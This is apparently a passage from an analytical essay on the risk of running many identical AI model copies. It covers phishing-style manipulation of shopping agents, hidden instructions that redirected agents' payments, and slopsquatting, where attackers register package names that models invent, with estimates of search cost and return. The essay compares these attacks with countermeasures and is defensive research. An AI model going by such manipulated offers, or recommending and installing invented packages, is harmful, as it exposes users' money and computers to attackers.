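The click rate ranged from 1.8 percent for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8 percent for one about vacation policy. If people's quirks were unrelated, all ten emails would have had about the same rate. The correlation coefficient ρ, used earlier for copies, can also measure how alike these employees were. An email picked at random from the ten had a 12.6 percent chance of fooling a random employee. One that had already fooled somebody had a 19.7 percent chance of fooling somebody else, because it was probably one of the more effective emails. This gives a ρ of about 0.08, compared with 1 for identical targets.

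People are therefore much less alike than copies of a model, but a swindler can still gain by trying several tricks on a few of them. At these click rates, the best of the ten emails would get a click from about 616 of 2,000 human buyers, and the worst from 36. The towel email, at a replay success rate of 0.9, would get an order from about 1,800 of 2,000 purchasing agents. The human figures also overstate the swindler's success, since not everyone who clicks would pay. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from a large university, where the click rate was 12.5 percent, but only 3.0 percent of recipients submitted login details in campaigns that could collect them.

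### Retries on people and on copies

One attempt on each of *N* people reaches *hN* of them, and one attempt on each of *N* copies reaches *sN*, so the results are the same when *h* = *s*. A second attempt can distinguish the two groups, because it may succeed on copies that resisted the first by chance but fail on people who always resist.

With *h* = *s* = 0.1, 22 attempts per target reach about 90 percent of copies, but only 10 percent of people if one in ten always falls for the trick and the rest never do.

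A person's susceptibility to phishing is probably somewhere between a fixed trait and an independent chance with each email. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, distinguishes stable characteristics, such as age and personality, from situational factors, such as reading email on a phone, and from what happens in the moment of reading. If only the situation and the moment mattered, retries would work as well on people as on copies, but the attacker would have to space them out, because a recipient who got twenty-two emails in one hectic afternoon would be in much the same state for most of them.

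The university records, which cover 17 simulated campaigns and 19,341 employees from 2016 to 2020, help show how stable susceptibility is. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next one they received 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who had not clicked. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of the repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. However, their estimates of the effect of the first click itself range from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and the highest would account for most of the gap.

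A simple mixture roughly matches these rates. Suppose half of all people never fall for a trick and the other half fall one time in five. The average rate is then 10 percent, rising to 20 percent among people who fell for a previous trick and dropping to 8.9 percent among people who escaped one.

| Targets | Reached after 1 attempt | After 5 | After 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, each with a 10% chance every time | 10% | 41% | 90% |
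| People, if one in ten always falls | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| People, if half never fall and half fall one time in five | 10% | 34% | 50% |
| People, if everyone has a fresh 10% chance every time | 10% | 41% | 90% |

Other mixtures fit equally well. Suppose susceptibility varies smoothly from person to person, following a beta distribution, with the same average and the same 20 percent chance that someone who has fallen for one attempt falls for the next. Then 22 attempts have about a 68 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

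In the hospital trial, 9.7 percent of employees had clicked at least once after the first month and 56 percent after the eighth. If the same people had been the most gullible every time, the total would have stopped near 31 percent, the rate for the most effective email. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given email, regardless of what they had done before, the total would have reached about 65 percent. The result of 56 percent is closer to the second figure, but this doesn't mean repeating one trick would work as well. The emails changed from month to month, and someone who ignores a notice about a parking ticket may still click on one about vacation policy.

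Copies can also differ in lasting ways. If one hotel's price rule always blocks the towel email, retrying there won't help, just as it wouldn't help with a person who never falls for it.

### Rehearsal, learning and warnings

A swindler who tests an email on one group of people can learn which wording works best on average, but little about whether a particular buyer outside that group will accept it. When the buyer is an AI model, a supplier can rent a copy of the model and, if the supplier guesses the context correctly, measure how likely the target itself is to be fooled.

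People can learn from being fooled, as they did when experimenters repeatedly took money from those with inconsistent preferences, but they seem to learn little from phishing exercises. In the hospital trial, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a worse result from a 15-month experiment with 14,733 employees of one company. The company sent half of them to a training page when they fell for a phishing email, and that half clicked 3,593 times in all, compared with 3,087 for the other half.

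A copy with fixed weights learns nothing from another copy's losses unless the owner passes on the lesson, for example through a shared memory, a new instruction or a filter. The lesson can then reach every copy the same day, whereas no training course reaches 2,000 human buyers that fast.

People warn one another without anybody arranging it. In the company experiment, employees could click a button to report a suspicious email. About 10 percent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. At those rates, a phishing email sent to 100 people in a company of 1,000 would produce 8 to 25 reports, probably including one within five minutes. Employees also made 918 reports of real phishing emails during the last five months, enough to identify 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

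Such warnings can spoil an experiment. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long test that involved more than 13,000 emails and was set up in a way that made employees less likely to warn each other. Warnings can also hinder a real mass mailing, but buyers at 2,000 separate small hotels don't share an office or a security department, and might never hear about each other's towel purchases. The hotels' purchasing agents could do better than these buyers if the software company had every agent forward suspicious offers to it.

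### Variation among people and among runs of a model

When people and models are given the same task in experiments, the models' answers usually vary less than people's. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor cook, and "only Mike can bake a cake" that he is a good one. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same 60 sentences, 20 times each in four layouts of the rating scale, at a temperature of 1.0. People's ratings for "only" averaged 4.31, while the model answered 5 in all 2,400 runs with "only".

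Changing the temperature made little difference, even at 2.0. Sampling can produce only alternatives that the model already gives some probability, and here there were hardly any. Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated runs of one model show noise around a single judgment, whereas variation between people reflects different interpretations of a sentence. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that sampling temperature was one of the main reasons models' answers varied less than people's. Both results may be right, since a higher temperature adds more variation when the model is less certain.

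*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports a wider comparison, in which 34 models and 106 people listed words beginning with a given letter. Some models, especially Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close to the human average, but none matched the range of human answers. Newer models and modes with extra reasoning often varied less. Neither experiment tried to trick anyone. The results make it more plausible that the same trick would get the same response from nearly every copy, but they don't show that the response would be bad.

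### Shopping agents

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested persuasion directly. They had 17 models choose between two products in an online shop, using 50 pairs of products, and 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs. In some trials the researchers added a line to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that the buyer chose a product:

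| Buyer | If the buyer saw the product first | If the product had the added line |
|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +9.9 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +31.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +0.5 |

Individual people may be easy to sway even when the average effect is small. One shopper may seek out best sellers while another avoids them, and the two cancel out in the average. This cancellation is the protection the premise describes, because a seller who shows everyone the same message gains only the average effect. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 all lean the same way, so the seller gains much more from them.

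The added line affected only eight of the 17 models more than it affected people, and it affected the other nine less. When both products had the same price and rating, the effect grew to 55.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62.1 for GPT-4o, but no people took that version of the test. Some models also responded strongly to ratings and prices, which is often what a customer wants. Telling six of the models that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the added lines.

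Defaults influence newer models too. Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 agents pick groceries in a simulated store. The agents were built on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Preselecting a product made the agents more likely to choose it. More reasoning weakened this effect, mainly in each company's flagship model. But it also made the agents more prone to social influence, mainly in the smaller models.

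A product's position on the page can affect an AI model's choice as much as persuasion can. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models eight products in two rows of four and shuffled the positions. They estimated that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5 percent of the time. Moving that product to the second or third place in the top row would make it about five times as likely to be chosen. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the two on the right, so a seller would need to know which model was buying to exploit this. Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, and a change like that could suddenly break an exploit or create a new one.

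Their statistical model also puts a price on a false endorsement. It gives each product *j* a score *U*ⱼ and assumes that the agent picks it with probability

exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 to a product's score, and the score falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. The label would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 24 percent. The seller could instead raise the price by 92 percent (exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92) and sell as much as before. The increase would be 65 percent for GPT-4.1 and 138 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the experiment the label came from the shop, but a dishonest towel supplier that forged the label could overcharge by far more than 30 percent.

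Honest-looking changes to a product's description can be enough to change what AI models buy. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model the sales figures from 200 trials and had it rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the best gained 23.6 points. These results came from a single attempt, and a seller testing rewrites in private could make hundreds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to small changes in wording among the ways models are unreliable and differ from people.

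### First offers and negotiation

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for restaurants and building contractors. Every model tested favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an agent that pays before the other offers arrive can't compare them. A supplier could exploit this bias by answering faster than its competitors.

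The same experiments tested fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden instructions. Hidden instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models to the dishonest seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these obvious manipulations but was still biased toward whoever came first.

An opening price can also strongly influence a negotiating agent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Agents worked out accurately what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained over a bag of rice. The seller's agent could have accepted $1.29 but described $1.95 as a "fair price", much as the towel supplier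 invents a "usual price".

People are prone to anchoring too, and neither experiment measured whether they would have done better. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarizes a comparison of people and models in bargaining games, which found that groups of each achieved similar total gains. The models made cautious proposals that the other side usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. A hotel that judged its agent only by the average deal could miss this difference, but a supplier that rehearsed against the agent would probably notice that it had to concede little.

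## A worked assessment: software packages that AI models invent

The towel email and its replay success rate of 0.9 are made up. Models that write code have a similar flaw that is real, and researchers have measured much of what the argument depends on, including how often anyone seems to have exploited the flaw.

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have written for common jobs, such as reading a PDF file. Most public packages for the Python language are on a registry called PyPI, and most for JavaScript are on one called npm. To install a package, a programmer types a command containing its name, and the computer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. Anyone with an email address can claim an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. A package can run its own code as soon as someone installs it.

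Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the install command fails. But an attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one and publish harmful code under it, which is known as slopsquatting. Any copy of the model that then suggests the name directs its user to the harmful package. The shared flaw is the model's tendency to invent that name, and the registered package is the exploit. Unlike the towel supplier, who could email all 2,000 hotels, this attacker has to wait for someone to ask a question that brings up the name.

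Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 recommended at least one nonexistent package in response to almost 30 percent of 457 questions. Models also kept telling people to install "huggingface-cli", a real tool whose package has a different name, so Lanyado registered a harmless package under the name the models used. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that it had 30,000 downloads in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 and says the cause of the downloads is unclear. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that Alibaba had copied the faulty command into a project's public instructions, so some people may have got the command from there.

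### How often models invent names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large study of invented packages, using 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

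Those models are long out of date. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers, one per question from each model. For the paper's fourth version, from November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and replaced all the earlier figures. A name counts as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it.

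| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini does best in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 32 percent of the questions. The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.6 percent of its packages, so the leading commercial models had not improved on that rate. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was no longer much worse than the others. Stronger models have come out since April, and their rates may differ.

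Some of the apparent progress by open models may come from better measurement. Tests can mistake a correct answer for an invention. For example, Python programmers install a package called "opencv-python" but refer to it in their code as "cv2", so a test that looks for a package named "cv2" can wrongly count it as invented. Mistakes of this kind were the largest of several that Churilov corrected, and the corrections together lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier methods had also counted modules that come with the programming language as invented packages, which inflated rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

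These rates cover thousands of different names, but an attacker gains only when a copy suggests a name the attacker has registered, so none of the rates is a replay success rate.

### How often the same name comes back

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led to an invented package and asked each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39 percent it never came back. Sampling therefore protects copies from many of the names but does almost nothing against the persistent ones. An attacker can run the same test and discard the names that don't recur. (Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true rate as low as 72 percent, so a careful attacker would run more.)

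Reducing randomness doesn't remove the flaw. When Djire and colleagues made eight small open models always choose the most likely token, the rate for Python fell only from 24.7 to 19.3 percent. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found that temperature had no significant effect on invented names in the programming language Rust. In the 2024 study, however, higher temperatures led to more invented names, especially above 1.

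The repetition test used four old models and repeated each question word for word, but two developers would rarely word a question identically. Churilov's data have no repeated questions, but they show how often names recur across different questions. The five models invented 2,282 distinct names and mentioned them 6,363 times. All five models invented 104 of these names, which came up about 26 times each. The other 2,178 came up an average of 1.7 times each. Few invented names are therefore worth registering. Even a typical one of the 104 appeared in only about one answer in 7,700, because most questions were about something else.

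The risk also depends on what a copy has read. An agent that looks up packages before recommending them might avoid most inventions, but Churilov did not test agents of this kind. Shared instructions can increase the risk, because an invented name in them can reach agents built on any model, including models that would never have invented it. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes an invented npm package, "react-codeshift", that had spread to 237 public code repositories through copied instruction files for AI agents. Nobody had registered the name until Eriksen claimed it in January 2026.

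### Names that several models share

In the 2024 study, 81 percent of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models were closely related. Zheng and colleagues got a similar result for Rust with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. After they excluded real parts of the language that the models had mistaken for packages, about 75 percent of the names each came from only one model. A business that switched models would therefore avoid most of the names its old model invented.

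The 104 invented package names common to all five models Churilov tested make up less than 5 percent of the distinct names but 42 percent of the mentions. An attacker who registers one of them can reach users of models from all four companies. The two Claude models were no more alike than models from different companies, and shared fewer names than most pairs did.

Two models are very unlikely to invent the same name by chance, so the shared names probably have a common cause. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and that models trained on them learn it. People read the same tutorials and may learn the same names. Fifty-four of the 104 names also differ by only one character from the name of a registered package, so some of them may be mistakes that programmers make too. Attackers were exploiting such confusion well before language models wrote much code,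 and Spracklen and colleagues cite more than 1,200 documented attacks in six years that relied on misleading package names. None of these studies gave people the same questions, so it is unknown whether programmers would choose the same wrong names as consistently. Their typing errors, at least, are probably less consistent, because a name can be mistyped in many ways, while a model often repeats one error exactly.

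Outsiders can't register some of the shared names. Four of the 16 npm names are in a section of the registry that belongs to an organization. PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 names on an earlier version of the list open to registration, but did not say which ones.

### The cost of the search and the possible return

Churilov paid an estimated $1,160 in fees to use the models, including only $11 for DeepSeek. Registering a name is free. The search cost in the break-even condition is therefore about $1,160, and the cost per attempt is close to zero.

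The return is much harder to estimate. Suppose developers ask these models a million questions like those in the study each day. A typical shared name would come up about 130 times a day. If one mention in ten leads to an installation, the attacker gets control of 13 computers a day. Criminals paid 10 to 18 cents per infected computer in the market Herley cited, so one name would bring in $1.30 to $2.34 a day. That is very little, but the attacker can register many names, and fifty would pay for the search in 10 to 18 days.

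The few real download figures vary enormously. According to the security company Aikido, where Eriksen works, react-codeshift drew only a couple of downloads a day after Eriksen claimed it. At that rate, fifty names would take two to four months to repay the search, and the harmful packages would have to stay on the registry throughout. Lanyado's package alone could have repaid the search if it had been harmful and most of its downloads were real installations. A developer's computer may also hold passwords to a company's systems, which would make it worth far more than 18 cents.

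### What happened to the invented names

On these assumptions, registering invented names looks like an easy way to make a modest profit, so one might expect attackers to have taken most of the good ones. The accidental publication of a list of shared names made it possible to check. Churilov had sent the list privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, on April 29, 2026. The next day it went online among the study's public files, where it stayed until November 7.

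Churilov then compared the published names with unpublished ones that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching the two groups by length and frequency. During those months, people registered none of the 87 published names in the comparison and two of the 101 unpublished ones. Publication had no detectable effect on registration, with a 95 percent interval from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5. But the experiment was small, and few people may have seen the list; one archived copy had 20 downloads. Publication also saved attackers little money, since anyone could produce a similar list for about $1,160.

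People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1 percent, within roughly six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and one of those was openly a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22.

The 1 percent figure could overstate the number of attacks, because people also register plausible names for honest reasons, and the study has no comparison group of plausible names that the models did not invent. It could also be too low, because it leaves out names registered before the models suggested them in April, and attackers may already have taken some of the best names by then.

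Some evidence suggests that they had. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed. However, the attackers may have chosen these names to catch human misspellings, and some may have been harmless researchers seeking rewards for finding security flaws. OpenSourceMalware, a security outlet, reports that such researchers were the source of 25 to 41 percent of the malicious packages added between October 2024 and January 2025 to the database Churilov used. The outlet also reports that someone did turn one invented name, Events Channel, into an attack. The package had 168,000 downloads and was still on npm after people had reported it. The download count doesn't show how many users got the name from a model.

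A registered name is not by itself a sign of an attack. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small models with prompts often designed to provoke inventions, and half of the package names that their software flagged were already on PyPI. It had flagged these mainly because of details such as the number of maintainers. One of them was "tabula", which models recommend for extracting tables from PDF files, although the right package is "tabula-py". Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that "tabula" is an unrelated program for formatting tables, last updated in November 2012.

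### Why exploitation is rarer than the arithmetic allows

Many mentions of a package never lead to an installation. In the 2024 study, only 7 percent of the models' outputs contained an explicit installation command. In the rest, a developer who runs the code gets an error, has to decide what to install, and may notice that something is wrong. Zheng and colleagues point out that in Rust, mentioning a package in the code doesn't download it, because the developer has to list it in a separate file. The assumed rate of one installation for every ten mentions may therefore be much too high.

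Invented names also go out of date. Even closely related models invent mostly different names, so when a developer releases a new model, many of the names an attacker has registered probably stop coming up, and the attacker has to search again. Names that all the models invent may last longer, but a registry can block each one for users of every model at once.

Attackers also have better options. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes an attack on August 28, 2026, in which someone exploited a mistake in a real npm package's release process to publish ten malicious versions of it. The package had 671,000 downloads a month, or about 22,000 a day, compared with a couple a day for react-codeshift. Even if slopsquatting remains economically viable because registration is free, as Churilov argues, it can still be a poor use of an attacker's time.

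Some of this protection depends on a person reading the model's answer before installing anything, but coding agents increasingly install packages themselves. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers registered an unclaimed package name that a website's documentation already mentioned. Within an hour, a large company's coding agent had contacted their server. No model had invented that name, so the experiment shows only how readily an agent may act on a bad name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that agents also invent the names of code repositories and add-on skills, and that invented skill names recur across models.

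### Removing the flaw

Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect against an attacker who has registered the invented name. The check only catches names that nobody has registered, which are harmless anyway.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the model's output. Whenever the model is writing an install command, the software rules out every token that can't lead to a name on an approved list. In tests of five models, invented packages fell to zero, and each answer took at most 0.3 seconds longer. But if the approved list is a current copy of the registry, an attacker can get onto it by registering a name. A list of vetted packages would keep the attacker out, but it would need constant updating and would block good new packages until they were vetted.

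Retraining can correct every copy at once, though it may do other damage. Spracklen and colleagues cut one small model's rate of invented packages from 16.1 to 2.7 percent by fine-tuning it on answers without them, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a more selective method that reduced inventions by 88 percent while preserving the model's programming ability. That method relies on the registry to tell real names from invented ones. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training will treat it as real and won't stop the model from recommending it.

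## Choosing between one well-guarded model and several different ones

A company with thousands of AI agents can run them all on one model and spend heavily on guarding it, or it can spread them over several models with different weaknesses. The safer choice depends mainly on how the harm grows with the share of agents an attacker compromises.

The towel email does harm roughly in proportion to the number of hotels it fools. Each hotel that pays loses its own money, so fooling 200 hotels is about a tenth as bad as fooling 2,000. But suppose the 2,000 hotels belong to one chain, and every agent can read the same database of guests' passport and card numbers. An attacker who gets one agent to send out the database gains nothing more by compromising the other 1,999.

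A second model limits how many hotels one towel email can reach. It does nothing to protect the guest database, and it gives the attacker another set of flaws to search. Schneier made the same objection to networks with two operating systems. Random sampling hardly protects the database either, because an exploit that succeeds in only 1 percent of replays has about a 95 percent chance of working on at least one of 300 copies.

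Some harms become serious only when nearly every copy fails. If the scheduling agents fail at one hospital, nearby hospitals can take its patients, unless their agents run on the same model and fail too. A second model is most valuable in cases like this.

### A fleet split between two models

Suppose the software company can run the hotels' agents on model A, which has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, or on model B, which has a 3 percent chance, perhaps because its developer spends less on security. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume an attacker finds any serious flaw in a model and can use it on every copy of that model.

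If all 2,000 hotels use model A, there is a 1 percent chance of losing all of them and a 99 percent chance of losing none. If half use each model, the average share lost is (1% + 3%)/2 = 2 percent. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one model has a flaw is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4 percent, and the chance that both do is 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.03 percent.

The models may also share flaws, for example because both were distilled from the same teacher model. If flaws common to both account for half a percentage point of each model's risk, the chance of losing every hotel is at least 0.5 percent, even if their other flaws are unrelated.

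| Arrangement | Average share lost | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing every hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Half on each, independent flaws | 2% | 4.0% | 0.03% |
| Half on each, half a point of risk in common | 2% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

For the guest database, the split is about four times as dangerous as using A alone. It is also worse for the towel purchases if the company cares only about the average loss, because that depends on how risky each model is, not on whether their flaws are independent. Using different models makes very large losses rarer, which justifies a higher average loss only if the very large losses are disproportionately bad.

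How disproportionate do they have to be? Let *h* be the harm from losing half the hotels and *H* the harm from losing them all. With independent flaws, the chance of losing exactly half is 3.94 percent, so the split is better when

0.0394*h* + 0.0003*H* < 0.01*H*,

which means that *H* must be more than about 4 times *h*. With half a point of risk in common, it must be more than about 6 times *h*. If B were as safe as A and their flaws were independent, anything above twice *h* would be enough.

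An uneven split lowers the average loss compared with an even one. With only a tenth of the hotels on B, the average share lost is 1.2 percent. If the flaws are independent, the chance of losing every hotel is still 0.03 percent, but there is a 0.97 percent chance of losing only the nine-tenths on A. A small reserve on another model therefore suits an organization that has to keep something running, like the hospitals, better than one that would go bankrupt if most of its copies failed.

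Splitting can also discourage attackers from searching at all. The example does not include this effect. In the earlier attack, each success gains 2 cents, the replay success rate is 0.1, and the search costs $1,000. Against 800,000 copies of one model, the attack brings in $1,600, for a profit of $600. If the copies are split evenly between two models equally hard to fool, each search exposes only 400,000 copies and brings in $800, which is less than the search costs.

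This protection is easily lost. If an exploit for one model works half as often on the other, one search brings in $1,200 and is profitable again. A weak second model also removes the protection, because an attacker might find an exploit against that model for a few hundred dollars. Even intact, the protection would not deter the towel supplier, because overcharging 1,000 hotels by 30 percent easily pays for a $1,000 search.

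### Six countermeasures

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank would then lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt this formula to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the harm extends. A countermeasure can reduce any of these three factors.

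| Countermeasure | How it reduces harm | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the fleet between models | One exploit works on fewer copies | Testing and maintaining each model | The same exploit works on both models |
| Voting among models | One exploit has to fool several models | More computing, and more refusals of honest orders | The models approve the same bad orders |
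| Artificial diversity within one model | An exploit that depends on a fixed detail works on fewer copies | Testing many variants | Known exploits work as often as before |
| Limits on each copy | Each success is worth less | Staff have to approve unusual orders | Many orders fall just under the limit |
| A few watched copies | The company notices an attack sooner | Staff time and slower payments | Losses appear only at unwatched hotels |
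| Central repair | One change protects every copy | Side effects on ordinary work | Reworded exploits succeed |

Two models give much more protection when both have to approve each order than when each serves half the hotels. In the example, an attack can then succeed only if both models are flawed. The probability of that is 0.03 percent if their flaws are independent and about 0.5 percent if half a percentage point of the risk is common to both. Even if both are flawed, the attacker needs a single email that exploits both flaws. These figures apply to the chance of any loss as well as the chance of total loss, so requiring both approvals helps even where one breach is enough to cause the harm, as long as the second model checks every request to the guest database.

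Requiring both approvals blocks more honest orders. If each model independently refuses 2 percent of them by mistake, the pair refuses about 4 percent. Requiring both also means that an attacker who wants to stop the hotels from buying anything has to fool only one of the models. The voting experiments showed that real models fail together more often than independent ones would, so a second approval may add less protection than the figure calculated for independent flaws.

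Limits can change the kind of harm as well as its size. If each agent can read only its own hotel's guest records, a thief has to compromise the agents at all 2,000 hotels to get the whole database, and the harm is again proportional to the share compromised. The company can enforce this restriction in ordinary software, so it works regardless of the model's flaws.

Suppose, similarly, that the payment software holds any order priced more than 5 percent above the last invoice. The towel supplier can then gain only $5 on a $100 order, instead of $30. At a replay success rate of 0.9, the total from 2,000 hotels drops from $54,000 to $9,000. This is still much more than the $1,000 the search costs, so the limit reduces the damage without deterring the supplier. The supplier could also raise the price by 5 percent with each order and be charging 34 percent too much by the sixth. Comparing each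 price with last year's would prevent this, but managers would have to approve more genuine price increases.

Watched copies work well for the same reason that exploits do: what happens to one copy is a good guide to what will happen to the others. Suppose managers carefully check every order at *w* of the *N* hotels, and the supplier emails the hotels in random order. The first watched hotel will on average be number

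(*N* + 1)/(*w* + 1)

in the sequence. With 20 watched hotels out of 2,000, this is about the 95th, by which time some 85 others have agreed to pay. With 100 watched hotels, it is about the 20th. If the hotels used two models, the company would need watched copies of each.

If a supplier sends all 2,000 emails in the same minute, the company has no time to react, so it should also hold payments for, say, a day. It should hold them at every hotel, because a supplier who noticed that only 20 hotels were slow to confirm could skip those 20.

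Central repair is fast because one update can reach every copy of a model, but a faulty update can reach every copy too. In 2024, a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). AI had no direct part in that outage, but a developer that can replace a model's weights for all its customers at once could make the same mistake. Trying the repair at a few hotels first reduces this risk but leaves the rest exposed for longer. A repair may also stop only the exploit that prompted it, as happened when KataGo's developer tried to remove the ring flaw.

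For the software company, limits on each copy look like the best place to start. They don't require a second model, they help against undiscovered exploits, and they give the watched copies and the repair more time to work.

### Artificial diversity and training on the same data

Address randomization stopped many attacks on ordinary software by changing something that didn't affect what the program did. The same approach can be used against some flaws in AI models, such as the preference Allouah and colleagues found in shopping agents for certain positions on a page. If software shuffled the offers before the agent read them, the model would still favor some positions, but no seller could reserve one. Honest sellers would lose nothing they were entitled to.

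Shuffling doesn't protect against the towel email, which works through its meaning. A full counterpart of address randomization would have to make copies respond differently to a misleading offer while every copy still judged honest offers well. Developers could attempt this by training several versions of the model separately.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyze how much separate training can achieve when all the versions must learn from one set of data. They consider *k* firms that each use a trained rule to accept or reject applicants, and calculate the probability that all *k* rules are wrong about the same person. If each firm had its own independent data, and each rule had a probability *q* of being wrong about that person, all *k* would be wrong with probability *q*^*k*.

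When several versions are trained on the same data, the probability that all of them are wrong depends on what causes the mistake. It can come from which examples happen to be in the data or from random choices the training program makes. Suppose there are three versions, and the probability *q* that any one of them is wrong is 0.1. If the program's random choices cause the mistake, making fresh choices for each version cuts the probability that all three are wrong to 0.001, but if a gap in the data causes it, all three share that gap and the probability stays at 0.1.

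Cohen and colleagues prove that retraining on the same data does help when the training method is "replicable". A replicable method is very likely to produce exactly the same rule from two different samples of data if the random choices are the same. The particular sample therefore hardly matters, and most of the variation between versions comes from the random choices, which each firm can make for itself. The probability that every version is wrong then shrinks exponentially as the number of versions grows, at a rate that depends on *q* and on how replicable the method is.

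Retraining cannot make up for missing data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people with unusual résumés, and the training data contain 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. The probability that the data include nobody from the group is 0.999^1,000, or 37 percent, and in that case every version may reject the whole group. With 5,000 applicants, the probability falls to 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, pushing the probability of a joint mistake below γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ), however many versions the firms train.

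If the aim is only to make joint mistakes rare on average, a simpler method is to split the data in half and train a separate rule on each half. Drawing on an earlier result, Cohen and colleagues observe that the average probability of a joint mistake is then at most proportional to *d*/*n*, where *n* is the amount of data and *d* measures how flexible the rules are. The corresponding limit for one rule trained on all the data can be larger by a factor of log(*n*/*d*). Two firms can therefore make fewer joint mistakes on average by using these two different rules than by using two copies of one rule.

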